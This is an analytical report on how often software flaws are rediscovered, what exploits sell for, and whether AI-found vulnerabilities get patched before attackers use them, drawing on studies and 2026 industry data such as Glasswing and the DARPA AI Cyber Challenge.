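The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the world's web traffic, went unnoticed for about three years. Then a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other. To measure how often this happens, Herr, Schneier and Morris (*Taking Stock*, 2017) collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, almost all of high or critical severity, from the records of four open-source projects and counted those that at least two parties had reported.

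| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so later rediscoveries rarely appear in the records, and the figure doesn't show that a flaw is safe after a month. A person affiliated with OpenSSL told the researchers that open-source projects might publish a patch within seven days, which would leave little time for a second report. OpenSSL's records also credit only one of Heartbleed's finders, so its 3.5% rediscovery rate is almost certainly too low.

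Criminals and spies don't report the flaws they find, so Herr and colleagues mostly measured how often defenders find the same flaws as one another. Ablon and Bogart came closer to measuring overlap between attackers and defenders. They studied data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, provided by a private group of vulnerability researchers, and believe the collection resembles what a sophisticated government might hold. They checked how often someone outside the group found and disclosed the flaws behind these exploits.

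Outsiders disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical year, 0.9% in a typical 90-day period, and about 40% over the whole 14 years. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before outsiders disclosed the flaw they relied on. A quarter lasted a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

The annual rate of 5.7% and the average life of 6.9 years seem inconsistent because they come from different calculations. If exploits faced the same risk every year, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that outsiders find 13.5% of them annually. But the 5.7% is the median across years for a stockpile that included exploits whose fate was unknown or whose flaws had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. Ablon and Bogart left out both groups when they estimated the average life. So part of the gap between their 5.7% and the 12.7% that Herr and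 colleagues found may come from how the rates were calculated.

The samples differ too. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported in popular open-source software, while the RAND exploits mostly affected closed products and came from specialists who chose flaws they could use. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such specialists look for different flaws and use different methods from people who report flaws publicly. For example, careful reading of code often turns up different flaws from fuzzing. Rediscovery also varied with severity. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that researchers rediscovered 16.9% of its most serious flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two categories.

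Moussouris and Siegel (2015), in *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, suggest that overlap varies with how hardened the software is. With funding from Facebook, they and their colleagues built a computer model in which attackers stockpile flaws while defenders find and patch some of the same ones. The model produced a 9% overlap for young software and 0.8% for hardened software. These figures depend on the parameters chosen for the simulation and were not measured in real programs.

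The pattern follows from differences in difficulty. If each side independently finds flaw i with probability p_i, an attacker finds Σp_i flaws on average and the defender also finds Σp_i² of them. The shared fraction is therefore about

Σp_i² / Σp_i.

A young program might have ten easy flaws that each side has a 50% chance of finding, and 1,000 hard ones with a 1% chance each. An attacker finds 15 flaws on average, and the defender also finds about 17% of those, nearly all of them easy. After the maker removes the easy flaws, the attacker still finds ten on average, but the defender finds only 1% of those. As a program matures, ordinary bug hunting therefore removes a smaller share of the flaws attackers have found.

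The difference between the estimates matters for governments that keep flaws for spying. Herr and colleagues note that Android had 287 recorded flaws of high or critical severity in 2016. At a rediscovery rate of 6%, other parties would independently find about 17 of them, but at 21.9% they would find 63. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last a long time, the US process for deciding which flaws to disclose would rarely favor disclosure. The best evidence would come from the stockpiles themselves, which are secret. When hackers leaked tools from the US National Security Agency, one of five serious flaws had already been found and patched, but Herr and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from so few flaws.

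Even by the highest of these figures, most flaws had only one known finder. So before AI, fixing a random flaw in mature software probably did little to disarm a skilled attacker. Defenders gained more from fixing flaws in young software, where both sides tended to find the easy ones.

### When both sides search with the same AI

Moussouris and Siegel found that the overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find strongly affected how quickly defenders could deplete the attackers' stockpile. They recommend paying for individual flaws and also for better tools and techniques for finding them, especially in mature software. Moussouris told Threatpost that the best attackers don't use tools because "they're that good", while defenders can't recruit enough experts of that caliber. A tool lets defenders apply one expert's skill to many programs. The recommendation is somewhat more credible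 because it comes partly from HackerOne, which earns its money from bounties on individual flaws.

Attackers and defenders now both use AI models, and shared tools led different people to the same flaws even before AI. Herr and colleagues counted cases in which Google's automated testing system and an outsider both found the same flaw in Chrome, because attackers can use a widely available fuzzer as easily as defenders can. Ablon and Bogart note that even deeply buried flaws could often be rediscovered if many researchers use the same techniques.

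This means a more consistent model can help the defender even if it finds no more flaws, provided that both sides use it and repairs come before attacks. In the earlier example, each side finds 50 of 100 flaws. If the two searches are unrelated, the attacker finds about 25 that the defender missed. If both sides use a model that always finds the same 50, the attacker finds none that the defender missed.

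But a perfectly consistent model also misses the same 50 flaws every time, and an attacker with a different model, or a skilled human, may find them. A less consistent model that finds each flaw in half of its searches would find about 97 of the 100 if the defender ran it five times. Defenders are therefore better off with varied searches, even if some find the same flaws again, and with enough consistency that a single search by an attacker rarely finds a flaw they missed.

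In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that AI has made people who use the same few public models more likely to find the same flaws, so nobody has exclusive knowledge of a flaw for long. But Vlcek also reports that when different analysis systems examined identical code, their findings barely overlapped. One security team said that it had found flaws every vendor missed, and that the vendors had found flaws its own system missed.

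Vlcek gives no counts for either claim and writes for Aisle, which sells AI-based flaw discovery and profits if customers believe that public models miss important flaws. Aisle also reports finding six vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none there. This is a concrete example of systems finding different flaws, but a company would naturally publicize such a case.

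Aisle's earlier finding that older public models could detect the same vulnerabilities as Mythos suggests more overlap. Both results could be right, since a model may recognize a flaw when it examines the right code but never reach that code in an open search. A direct test would give several models the same unfamiliar code and budget, run each of them many times, and compare the confirmed flaws within and between models. How much defenders gain from using the same model as attackers would depend on how often its runs find the same flaws, and their remaining exposure would depend on what the other models find.

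Defenders who search for flaws with the same public model as attackers can make attacks more expensive, although Vlcek calls such a search a tie, not a defense. If defenders repair everything the model finds, attackers have to pay for a better model, rarer skills or more searching. This favors defense if it raises attackers' costs by a larger proportion than defenders' costs. It protects less against a state with its own models than against a criminal who relies on public ones.

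### Four goods with different prices

If AI is making exploitable flaws easier to find, their prices might change. But sellers offer several different goods, which *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) separates into defects, exploit primitives, chains and access. A primitive uses a flaw to do one useful thing, such as reading protected memory. A chain combines several steps, for instance to get from a malicious web page to full control of a phone. Buyers usually want access, and lasting access requires someone to keep the exploit working as the target changes.

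*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) compiles prices from sources of very different quality and distinguishes documented payments from advertised offers and estimates. The following examples from the compilation are based on documents, press reports or a seller's own account.

| What was for sale | Buyer and date | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit for the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system | US agency, 2007 | $50,000 | Seller's published account |
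| Exploit for Adobe Flash, not exclusive | Hacking Team, 2013 | $45,000 | Leaked emails |
| Exploit for gaining more control in Windows, exclusive | Hacking Team, 2014 | $95,000 | Leaked emails |
| Chain for Adobe Reader and an operating-system kernel | Hacking Team, 2014 | About $200,000 | Leaked emails |
| Way into a locked iPhone | FBI, 2016 | $900,000 | Press reports |
| Eight exploits stolen from a US defense contractor | Operation Zero, 2020–2025 | $1.3 million in total | Court case |
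| Pegasus spyware, installed and used on ten phones | Governments, 2016 | $1.15 million | Leaked price list |

Hacking Team sold spyware to governments, and Operation Zero is a Russian exploit broker. The last row is an asking price for a complete service, so we can infer little from it about the price of any flaw the service uses. Lasting access can also cost extra. A maker of the Predator spyware charged about €9,000 per successful infection, plus €3 million for an option that made the infection persist.

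Brokers advertise much higher prices than most documented prices. Operation Zero publicly offered up to $20 million but paid an average of about $162,500 per stolen exploit. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the maximum may apply to a rarer kind of exploit and a thief may accept less than someone who paid for the research. According to the compilation, brokers have historically paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximums.

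The bias doesn't always run in that direction. Ablon and Bogart spoke to one research firm whose prices were three to five times those on the broker Zerodium's public list. That list showed what Zerodium would pay researchers, while the firm may have been quoting what its customers paid. Readers can therefore misjudge a price by several times, in either direction, if they don't know which stage of the trade it comes from.

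The same exploit can also be worth very different amounts to different buyers. One agency offered $10,000 for the Linux exploit in the table. Another offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version of Linux, and later bought it for $50,000.

A defender who can't outbid a spy agency can sometimes buy a flaw earlier, before the agency has any use for it. Moussouris and Siegel give the example of Microsoft, which offered $11,000 for flaws in a test version of Internet Explorer 11. Few attackers would pay for an exploit against a browser that hardly anyone used yet, so Microsoft had little competition, and researchers reported 18 serious flaws. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a summary of the same research, concludes that price alone doesn't control the market.

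### What the prices can show

Other things being equal, making software harder to attack should raise the price of an exploit, because the seller needs more skill, more time or a longer chain of flaws. Making flaws cheaper to find should lower the price by increasing supply. A higher risk that someone else will find the same flaw should also lower it, because buyers pay for the time an exploit keeps working.

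Some contracts reflect that risk. Hacking Team paid for one Flash exploit in installments, half at first and a quarter in each of the next two months. The installments probably protected the company if someone patched the flaw soon after the sale.

Cheaper discovery and shorter exploit lives both lower the price of an exploit, but they affect attackers very differently. If an exploit costs C and lasts L years on average, an attacker who always needs a working one spends about C/L per year. The prices in the table are invented. The average lives are 6.9 years, as in the RAND data, and 1.4 years, which is about how long a few exploits that the RAND group had bought from outsiders lasted before someone disclosed their flaws.

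| Price of an exploit | Average life | Yearly cost of always having one |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 6.9 years | $145,000 |
| $200,000 | 6.9 years | $29,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 1.4 years | $714,000 |
| $200,000 | 1.4 years | $143,000 |

If AI cuts both the price and the average life of an exploit to a fifth, a spy agency that wants permanent access is no better off, because it must replace its exploits five times as often. A falling price alone therefore doesn't show that AI favors attackers. But a criminal who needs an exploit for only one month saves almost 80%, since an exploit with an average life of 1.4 years still has a 94% chance of lasting that month if its risk of failure is constant over time. Shared discovery tools thus weaken long-term stockpiles more than quick attacks.

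d'Antoine expects shorter lives to change the market and calls the new product a "half-day". It is an exploit for a flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, in software that AI models search so heavily that the buyer has to assume someone will find the flaw soon. In d'Antoine's words, it is already "halfway to n", meaning halfway to becoming an n-day. One reason is that many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and help train their models. Popular products make the best training targets, so the models are likely to become good at finding flaws in the same software that exploit buyers care about.

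A buyer of a half-day also faces a greater risk of paying for something that it or a rival already has. It can't easily check, because customers usually can't inspect an exploit before buying it. If the seller found the flaw using a model that someone else controls, whoever controls the model may have learned of the flaw too. This leak would hurt attackers more than defenders, because an exploit seller depends on secrecy, while a software maker plans to tell its users about the flaw eventually.

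D'Antoine argues that the half-day still has value because some targets may never receive a patch, and a customer can use an exploit before it expires. D'Antoine works for Margin Research, a small security firm in New York, and writes as a member of the offensive security industry, where sellers benefit if customers keep buying exploits and decide faster. The argument fits what is known about shared tools, but confirming it would take data on how long exploits in heavily searched software now last compared with similar exploits in other software.

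Vlcek disagrees that discovery is becoming a commodity. Brokers now offer $7 million to $9 million for the most valuable exploits, up from $1.5 million in 2016 and $2.5 million in 2019, even though automated search has improved throughout that time. Vlcek agrees that shallow flaws and exploits for already disclosed flaws have lost most of their value, but argues that the best exploits became more expensive because better search makes the flaws that everyone else misses scarcer.

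Despite their apparent disagreement, both accounts expect flaws that common models find to lose value quickly. Vlcek's prices are for the rare exploits at the top of the market. They are advertised offers for complete exploit chains, which can become more expensive because phone makers have improved their defenses, even if each flaw is cheaper to find. Prices also began rising well before current AI models existed. So the offers are compatible with discovery becoming a commodity, and they don't support Aisle's commercial claim that only exclusive discovery reduces risk.

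Demand can raise prices even when flaws are no harder to find. The FBI paid $900,000 for a way into an iPhone during one prominent investigation, when it urgently needed one and had few suppliers. Ablon and Bogart found that once researchers had a usable flaw, they typically needed only 22 days to write the exploit, and concluded that most of an exploit's cost comes from its scarcity and its value to the buyer rather than from labor. If AI halved that labor, the seller might keep the savings as profit, and the price would fall only when competitors offered something equivalent.

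Exclusivity also complicates price comparisons. Hacking Team's $45,000 Flash exploit was not exclusive, so the seller could offer it to others and may have earned much more in total. An exclusive exploit should cost more because one payment has to replace all those sales, and because attacks are less likely to be noticed when fewer customers use the exploit. If AI makes exclusivity impossible to guarantee, sellers might sell to several customers instead, and the price per sale would fall even if attackers as a group paid as much as before.

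Secrecy also makes the known sales unrepresentative, because outsiders learn about sales mainly through leaks, prosecutions and the occasional participant who talks. Many of the documented prices are more than ten years old and involve products such as Flash that few people still use. Offers are easier to follow over time, but brokers can use them as advertising.

A more informative comparison would track actual sales of similar exploits on similar terms, for software that AI models search heavily and software they rarely search. If d'Antoine is right, exploit prices and lifetimes should fall faster for the heavily searched software. If hardening is driving prices, they should rise most for targets that have added new protections, whether or not AI searches them.

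The best-known exploit prices would still be a poor guide to the risk an ordinary organization faces. Vlcek points out that the worst flaw for a typical company is often in a remote-access device, an email gateway or a file-transfer program, not in a phone. Attackers used an ordinary kind of flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to breach thousands of organizations. A hospital can be cheap to breach even when a chain of phone exploits draws a $9 million offer. Investment in more reliable search for flaws may therefore protect more people when defenders use it on neglected business software than when they use it on the products with the most expensive exploits.

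## Are flaws repaired before attackers use them?

Finding a flaw helps defenders only once someone has confirmed it and released a patch, and the people who run the software have installed that patch. If an AI tool finds 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers can confirm and fix 100, the other 900 join a queue. A second tool that finds another 1,000 only makes the queue longer. An intruder who gets into the maintainers' bug tracker can read about every flaw in the queue.

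### What a patch gives away

Repairing a flaw in public also shows attackers where it was, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program and see which lines changed. For example, if the new version rejects names longer than 64 characters, a longer name probably did some damage in the old one. AI models can make this comparison cheaply, as Lee's test with Firefox showed.

So if a defender's tool finds a flaw that no attacker knew about, the patch protects owners who install it and, for a while, endangers the rest. How many it endangers depends on how fast exploits appear and how fast owners install. Suppose owners install at a steady rate and half have done so after m days. The share of machines still open after t days is then

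2^(−t/m).

| Half of owners have installed after | Open if an exploit appears on day 4 | On day 30 | On day 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 days | 97% | 79% | 53% |
| 14 days | 82% | 23% | 2% |
| 3 days | 40% | 0.1% | near 0% |

The top row is close to current practice. The credit-rating agency Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch flaws with evidence of exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). For slow owners, an exploit that arrives on day 4 instead of day 80 less than doubles the share of machines still unpatched, because about half were still unpatched on day 80. For owners who take two weeks to patch, the share rises from 2% to 82%. Faster exploit writing therefore increases exposure most for careful organizations that used to patch quickly enough.

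When a company fixes a web service on its own servers, customers don't need to install a patch, so attackers can't study one to find the flaw and exploit it in systems that haven't been updated.

### The record for 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares disclosures with known attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the number of new CVEs rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Attackers used only 0.23% of the 2026 disclosures, but the average number of exploited vulnerabilities per month rose by two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6.

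Zero-days account for part of that rise, increasing from an average of eight a month to 11. If Google's totals include zero-days, exploited n-days rose from between two and three a month to between six and seven. Google's researchers say it is "possible" that attackers are using AI to study patches, announcements and sample exploits because that is easier than finding new zero-days.

The exploited flaws were also more serious. By the end of August, Google had counted 75 that it rates as high risk, compared with 28 in all of 2025. In Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, says exploits for such flaws are expected to work reliably and on a wide scale.

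*State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, identified 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, only 10% more than in the previous six months, even though the number of new CVEs grew by 45%. About 200 vulnerabilities had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck also gathered 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is roughly its rate for all vulnerabilities. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

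VulnCheck's total is much larger than Google's partly because it includes old flaws that attackers began to use in 2026. A third of VulnCheck's cases are in content management systems, which people use to run websites, and many of those are in WordPress plugins.

One of the 14 flaws is in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, which technicians use to control other people's computers from a distance. An AI research agent called Hacktron found that an attacker could make the software run commands without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers stole data, gave themselves more control and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency.

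Hacktron's discovery helped customers who patched in the first few days and probably hurt those who took two weeks. Neither Greig nor Markovic reports that the attackers used AI, and the attackers may not have needed it, since the flaw could be exploited without logging in. The case shows how a defender's AI tool can lead to attacks even if the attackers have no such tool.

### Two readings of the same numbers

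Defenders may be reaching most flaws before attackers do. VulnCheck thinks that, for now, giving defenders better models is more likely to strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before the software's makers. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 says there has been a "real explosion" in the discovery of flaws, but a surge in exploitation "hasn't materialized" (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026).

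A falling exploitation rate is weak evidence that flaws are repaired before attackers use them. If disclosures double and attackers exploit as many flaws as before, the rate halves but no one is safer. Victims care about the number of attacks, which rose in Google's data and, more slowly, in VulnCheck's. If finding flaws early helps, it does so by preventing attacks, and neither study can measure how many were prevented.

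The less hopeful reading is that finding flaws with AI gives attackers n-days (publicly known flaws) faster than owners can install patches. Google's figures fit this reading but don't prove it. Without AI, some of the exploited flaws would still have become public, and attackers might have found others and used them secretly for years.

Three gaps in the data affect both readings. The first is that evidence of exploitation often arrives late. Of VulnCheck's 495 cases, 148 involved flaws that had been public for more than a year, so the count of 14 exploited AI-found flaws will probably grow. This delay makes defenders' recent record look better than it is.

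Markovic notes that cloud providers often fix AI-discovered flaws without requesting a CVE. The CVE catalog therefore omits some of the most successful repairs, which makes defenders' record look worse than it is. Missing attribution could bias the figures in either direction, because CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery and an attacker who finds a zero-day with AI has no reason to credit the model.

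Google's data also suggest that AI-found flaws are more useful to attackers. Half of them let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine over a network (remote code execution), compared with 26% of other flaws. Google mostly attributes the difference to researchers' tendency to aim their agents at important systems. That choice is sensible, but it makes delays in installing fixes more dangerous.

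### Where Glasswing's findings went

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to a capable model, shows where the backlog forms. By July, VulnCheck had traced 126 published CVEs to the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic reported, and attackers had exploited one of those CVEs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) updates those counts to 37,966 findings, 442 CVEs and two exploited flaws. The later stages in the table below come from VulnCheck's count, as reported in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

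| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 |
| Entries in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Entries left without duplicates and withdrawals | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers, including those since fixed | 5,083 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

About 4% of the reported flaws have a recorded fix, which is very low. This is a fairer measure than the share of all findings that were fixed, which is 0.6%. That percentage means little because findings include every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked it, according to the glossary of Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

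Even this figure probably understates the repairs. VulnCheck has found twice as many CVEs credited to Anthropic as the ledger has fixes, and most of the ledger's entries are less than three months old. Anthropic gives maintainers time to repair a flaw before it publishes details, and it considers their workload when it contacts them. This secrecy protects users, but it also means that no one can yet judge from the few exploited Glasswing flaws how dangerous the rest would be.

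The trend is harder to dismiss. Between VulnCheck's September and November updates, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. Duplicates also jumped from two to 1,670. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as an entry that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump shows that Claude often reports one bug more than once. VulnCheck takes it as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but the count doesn't measure how often outsiders find the same flaws.

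Much of the backlog forms before any maintainer sees a report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws by October but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Meanwhile, models had gone from finding under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, to finding over 85%. At this point, defenders would gain far more from a model that could confirm flaws without human review than from one that finds still more of them.

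Anthropic has responded by letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. This shifts the checking to people who know the code better but have less time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 of them by early November. Nineteen of those weren't vulnerabilities, and the other six were of low severity.

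Anthropic puts its rate of true findings at 94.2%. That figure covers only findings that outside security firms have reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix. A maintainer may correctly decide that a confirmed bug doesn't threaten anyone. Researchers have also searched curl very thoroughly, so fewer real flaws remain and false alarms make up a larger share of the reports, which can waste the most careful maintainers' time even if the model is accurate on average.

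### Why measures of time to exploitation disagree

Published estimates of how long owners have before an attack range from three days to nine months.

| Who measured | Sample | Typical time from publication to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity | Average of 3 days, with 71% within a week |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | 495 newly exploited flaws of any age | Median of 80 days, with 23% on or before publication |
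| Steelwise, a British consultancy | 1,656 flaws in a US government catalog | Median of 272 days, with 13% on or before publication |

The last row comes from *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026), which analyzes the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalog of exploited flaws. CISA started the catalog in late 2021 and added many older flaws to it, so some of the long delays reflect when the agency listed a flaw rather than when attackers first used it. The same problem limited Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's attempt to determine whether patches came before attacks.

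A study of recent flaws has the opposite bias, because it can't include attacks that haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers eventually exploit ten flaws, 1, 2, 3, 5, 20, 80, 200, 400, 900 and 1,500 days after publication. The median is 50 days. A study that ends after 30 days would include only the first five attacks and report a median of three days. Both medians are correct for the attacks they cover, but the second is lower because the study ended early, even though attackers are no faster.

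Results also depend on the severity of the flaws sampled. Of Rapid7's 43 flaws, 34 required neither a login nor any action by the victim, which makes them attractive to attackers and quick to use. A sample made up mostly of flaws in website plugins would produce different results.

For these reasons, a change within one series is better evidence than a comparison between series. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026, which suggests attackers are getting faster. But the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%, and the number exploited in the first month hardly changed. The shorter median may partly reflect a different mix of products.

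An owner has to prepare for attacks on both new and old flaws. Current CISA guidance recommends patching within as little as three days when, for example, attackers are already using a flaw or could automate its use. That would have been just fast enough for the BeyondTrust flaw. But 30% of VulnCheck's cases were more than a year old when evidence of exploitation appeared, and routine maintenance could have prevented many of those attacks.

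### Can AI write the patches?

Attackers gain little from tools that write better patches, so investing in them should favor defense more clearly than investing in tools that find flaws. The benefit depends on how often the patches remove the flaw without breaking anything else.

The largest test so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, held from 2023 to 2025. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The scored tasks came from 24 open-source projects and contained 63 known flaws. The organizers had written most of these flaws, modeling them on real ones. A patch earned up to six points and an input that triggered a flaw up to two, because a patch saves developers more work. The organizers tested each patch against every team's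 triggering inputs, so that a system couldn't score by blocking only the input it knew about.

The winner, Team Atlanta, reports in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that it submitted plausible patches for 42 flaws and that the organizers accepted 31 after inspecting them by hand. *PatchIsland* (2026) defines a plausible patch as one that stops the input that triggers the flaw from working and passes the functional tests, which doesn't guarantee that the patch is correct. About a quarter of the team's plausible patches failed the inspection, but the organizers didn't publish their reasons, so the team couldn't tell which ones.

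If a maintainer applied such patches without reading them, they would get 31 good patches for every 11 bad ones. This would do more good than harm only if a bad patch did, on average, less than 2.8 times as much harm as a good one did good. That may be true for a hobby project, but it wouldn't be for a hospital's record system. The contest also penalized errors less than most maintainers would. A system that was right in only half of its submissions on a task lost just 6% of its points for that task.

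Team Atlanta used several different agents. The best one produced plausible patches for 29 flaws, and together they covered 42. But someone still has to choose among the candidate patches, and tests aren't always enough for making that choice.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give the example of a bug in range(), a function in the programming language PHP that lists the values between two endpoints. The function crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. The developers corrected the faulty check that treated this combination as text. A more defensive patch checks the endpoints at the point of the crash and returns an error unless both are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests. But the defensive patch rejects a number paired with a numeral written as text, such as 9.9 and '0',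 which PHP is supposed to accept.

The developers had added a test for this case along with their repair. Le and colleagues collected 112 real bugs with such tests from 84 projects and had AI agents try to repair them. Newer models were better at stopping the crash but only slightly better at passing the developers' tests. A patch that fails these tests can still close the hole, as the defensive PHP patch does, but the maintainer can't safely accept it as it is.

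*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reports that 24.8% of AI-written security patches were fully correct, 51.4% failed on both security and function, and 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure. Patches of the last kind are more dangerous than ones that break the program, because a maintainer's good tests will catch a broken program but won't reveal that a working one is still open to attack. Publishing such a patch would also show attackers where to look for a flaw they can still use.

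These results probably understate what current models can do, because Le and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.0, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, and the contest took place in August 2025. The results are more useful for showing which errors pass ordinary tests than for estimating today's error rate.

Programmers with an AI assistant can still fail to repair flaws. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) reports a pilot study in which people working alone produced effective patches in seven of 16 attempts, and people with AI did so in eight of 16. People working alone submitted two "fake fixes" (the study's term) and those with AI submitted none, but those with AI ran out of time more often. The sample is much too small to show whether AI helped.

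People still have to decide what a program is supposed to do, since the code doesn't always make that clear, as in the PHP example. They also decide whether a bug matters, when to release a repair and who is responsible if the repair fails. According to TNW (2026), a person must review and approve every patch that Anthropic's scanning service proposes. TNW also reports that Anthropic has put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security. The fund will pay for, among other things, patching flaws in widely used projects and automating that work so that other projects can copy it.

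Spending on tests may help defenders as much as spending on better models. Each test of what a program should do lets a maintainer reject some bad patches without reading them, whichever model wrote them. Attackers can read an open-source project's tests, but they gain much less from them than from a list of unrepaired flaws.

### Who installs the repairs

Even a perfect patch protects a machine only if the owner installs it. The Moody's report found that owners took a median of 87 days to fix exploited flaws and 107 days to fix the rest, so they treat exploited flaws as only slightly more urgent. The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws from the previous two years, and owners may have sped up since then.

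Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most discussion of AI and security focuses on defenders like Google, which can use teams of AI agents to find and repair flaws in its code before release. They think it should focus instead on "trailing-edge" organizations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

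Such neglect could be reasonable while skilled attackers were scarce. Murphy and Stone, like Irregular, expect AI to end that scarcity. They also expect exploits to arrive so much sooner that a company that matches today's best defenders will still be too slow.

This changes the prediction of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which favors defenders in the long run only if they keep investing. If the defender never removes more than ten of the 100 flaws in their example, an attacker who finds 10% of the flaws has nine usable ones on average. An attacker who finds 50% has 45, and one who finds 90% has 81. When both sides' investment grew equally, the number of usable flaws peaked at 25 and then fell. With the defender's repairs limited to ten, it never falls as the attacker finds more flaws, even if better tools are available to the defender.

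The attacks that Murphy and Stone predict haven't clearly arrived. Rapid7 found operational use of AI in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. Moody's attributes the absence of large autonomous campaigns to computing costs and restricted access to the best models, and expects both barriers to be temporary. The British survey is also an imperfect measure because it asked about policies, and a shop whose computers update automatically may be well protected without one.

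When well-equipped defenders discover more flaws, patching can become harder for these organizations. Microsoft's October 2026 release alone covered more than 1,400 CVEs. Suppose a hospital's administrator can test and install 40 patches a month, and the number the hospital needs rises from 35 to 70. After a year, a team that had been keeping up would be 360 patches behind. To keep pace, the hospital would have to spend nearly twice as much on patching, while attackers would get the extra n-days (flaws that are already public) for almost nothing. Unless the repairs raise attackers' costs by a larger proportion than the hospital's, the balance for this hospital shifts toward offense.

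The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts, expects AI to favor attackers in the near term for a similar reason. AI can speed up the steps of an attack, but patching is harder to speed up because teams must coordinate and take care not to break things. The consultation sees a possible long-term advantage for defenders if they sustain investment and coordinate. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) also expects code to become harder to exploit eventually, after a "critical window of risk". Both forecasts are judgments, and neither includes an estimate of how long the window will last.

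More reliable patches could shorten the delay before installation, because fear of a bad update is one reason owners wait. Suppose a clinic would lose $20,000 if an update broke its systems. Testing the update for two weeks would prevent that loss, but the wait carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in that costs $500,000, for an expected loss of $500. If one update in 20 breaks something, installing immediately has an expected cost of $1,000, so the clinic should wait. If only one in 100 does, the expected cost is $200, so it should install the same day. A software maker that tests its patches better can therefore speed up installation at thousands of clinics that have no AI tools of their own.

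Automatic updates and supplier-run services also help, because they remove work from the people with the least time for it. But no improvement in patching can fix new flaws in a device whose maker has stopped issuing patches. CISA issued a separate directive in early 2026 about such devices at the edge of government networks.

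## Preventing whole classes of flaws

A hospital that can't keep up with 70 patches a month would be safer with software that needed only 35. Getting better at finding flaws can't lower that number in the short run, because each repair is another patch to install. If programmers never introduce a flaw, or the computer makes it useless to attackers, defenders don't have to race to repair it.

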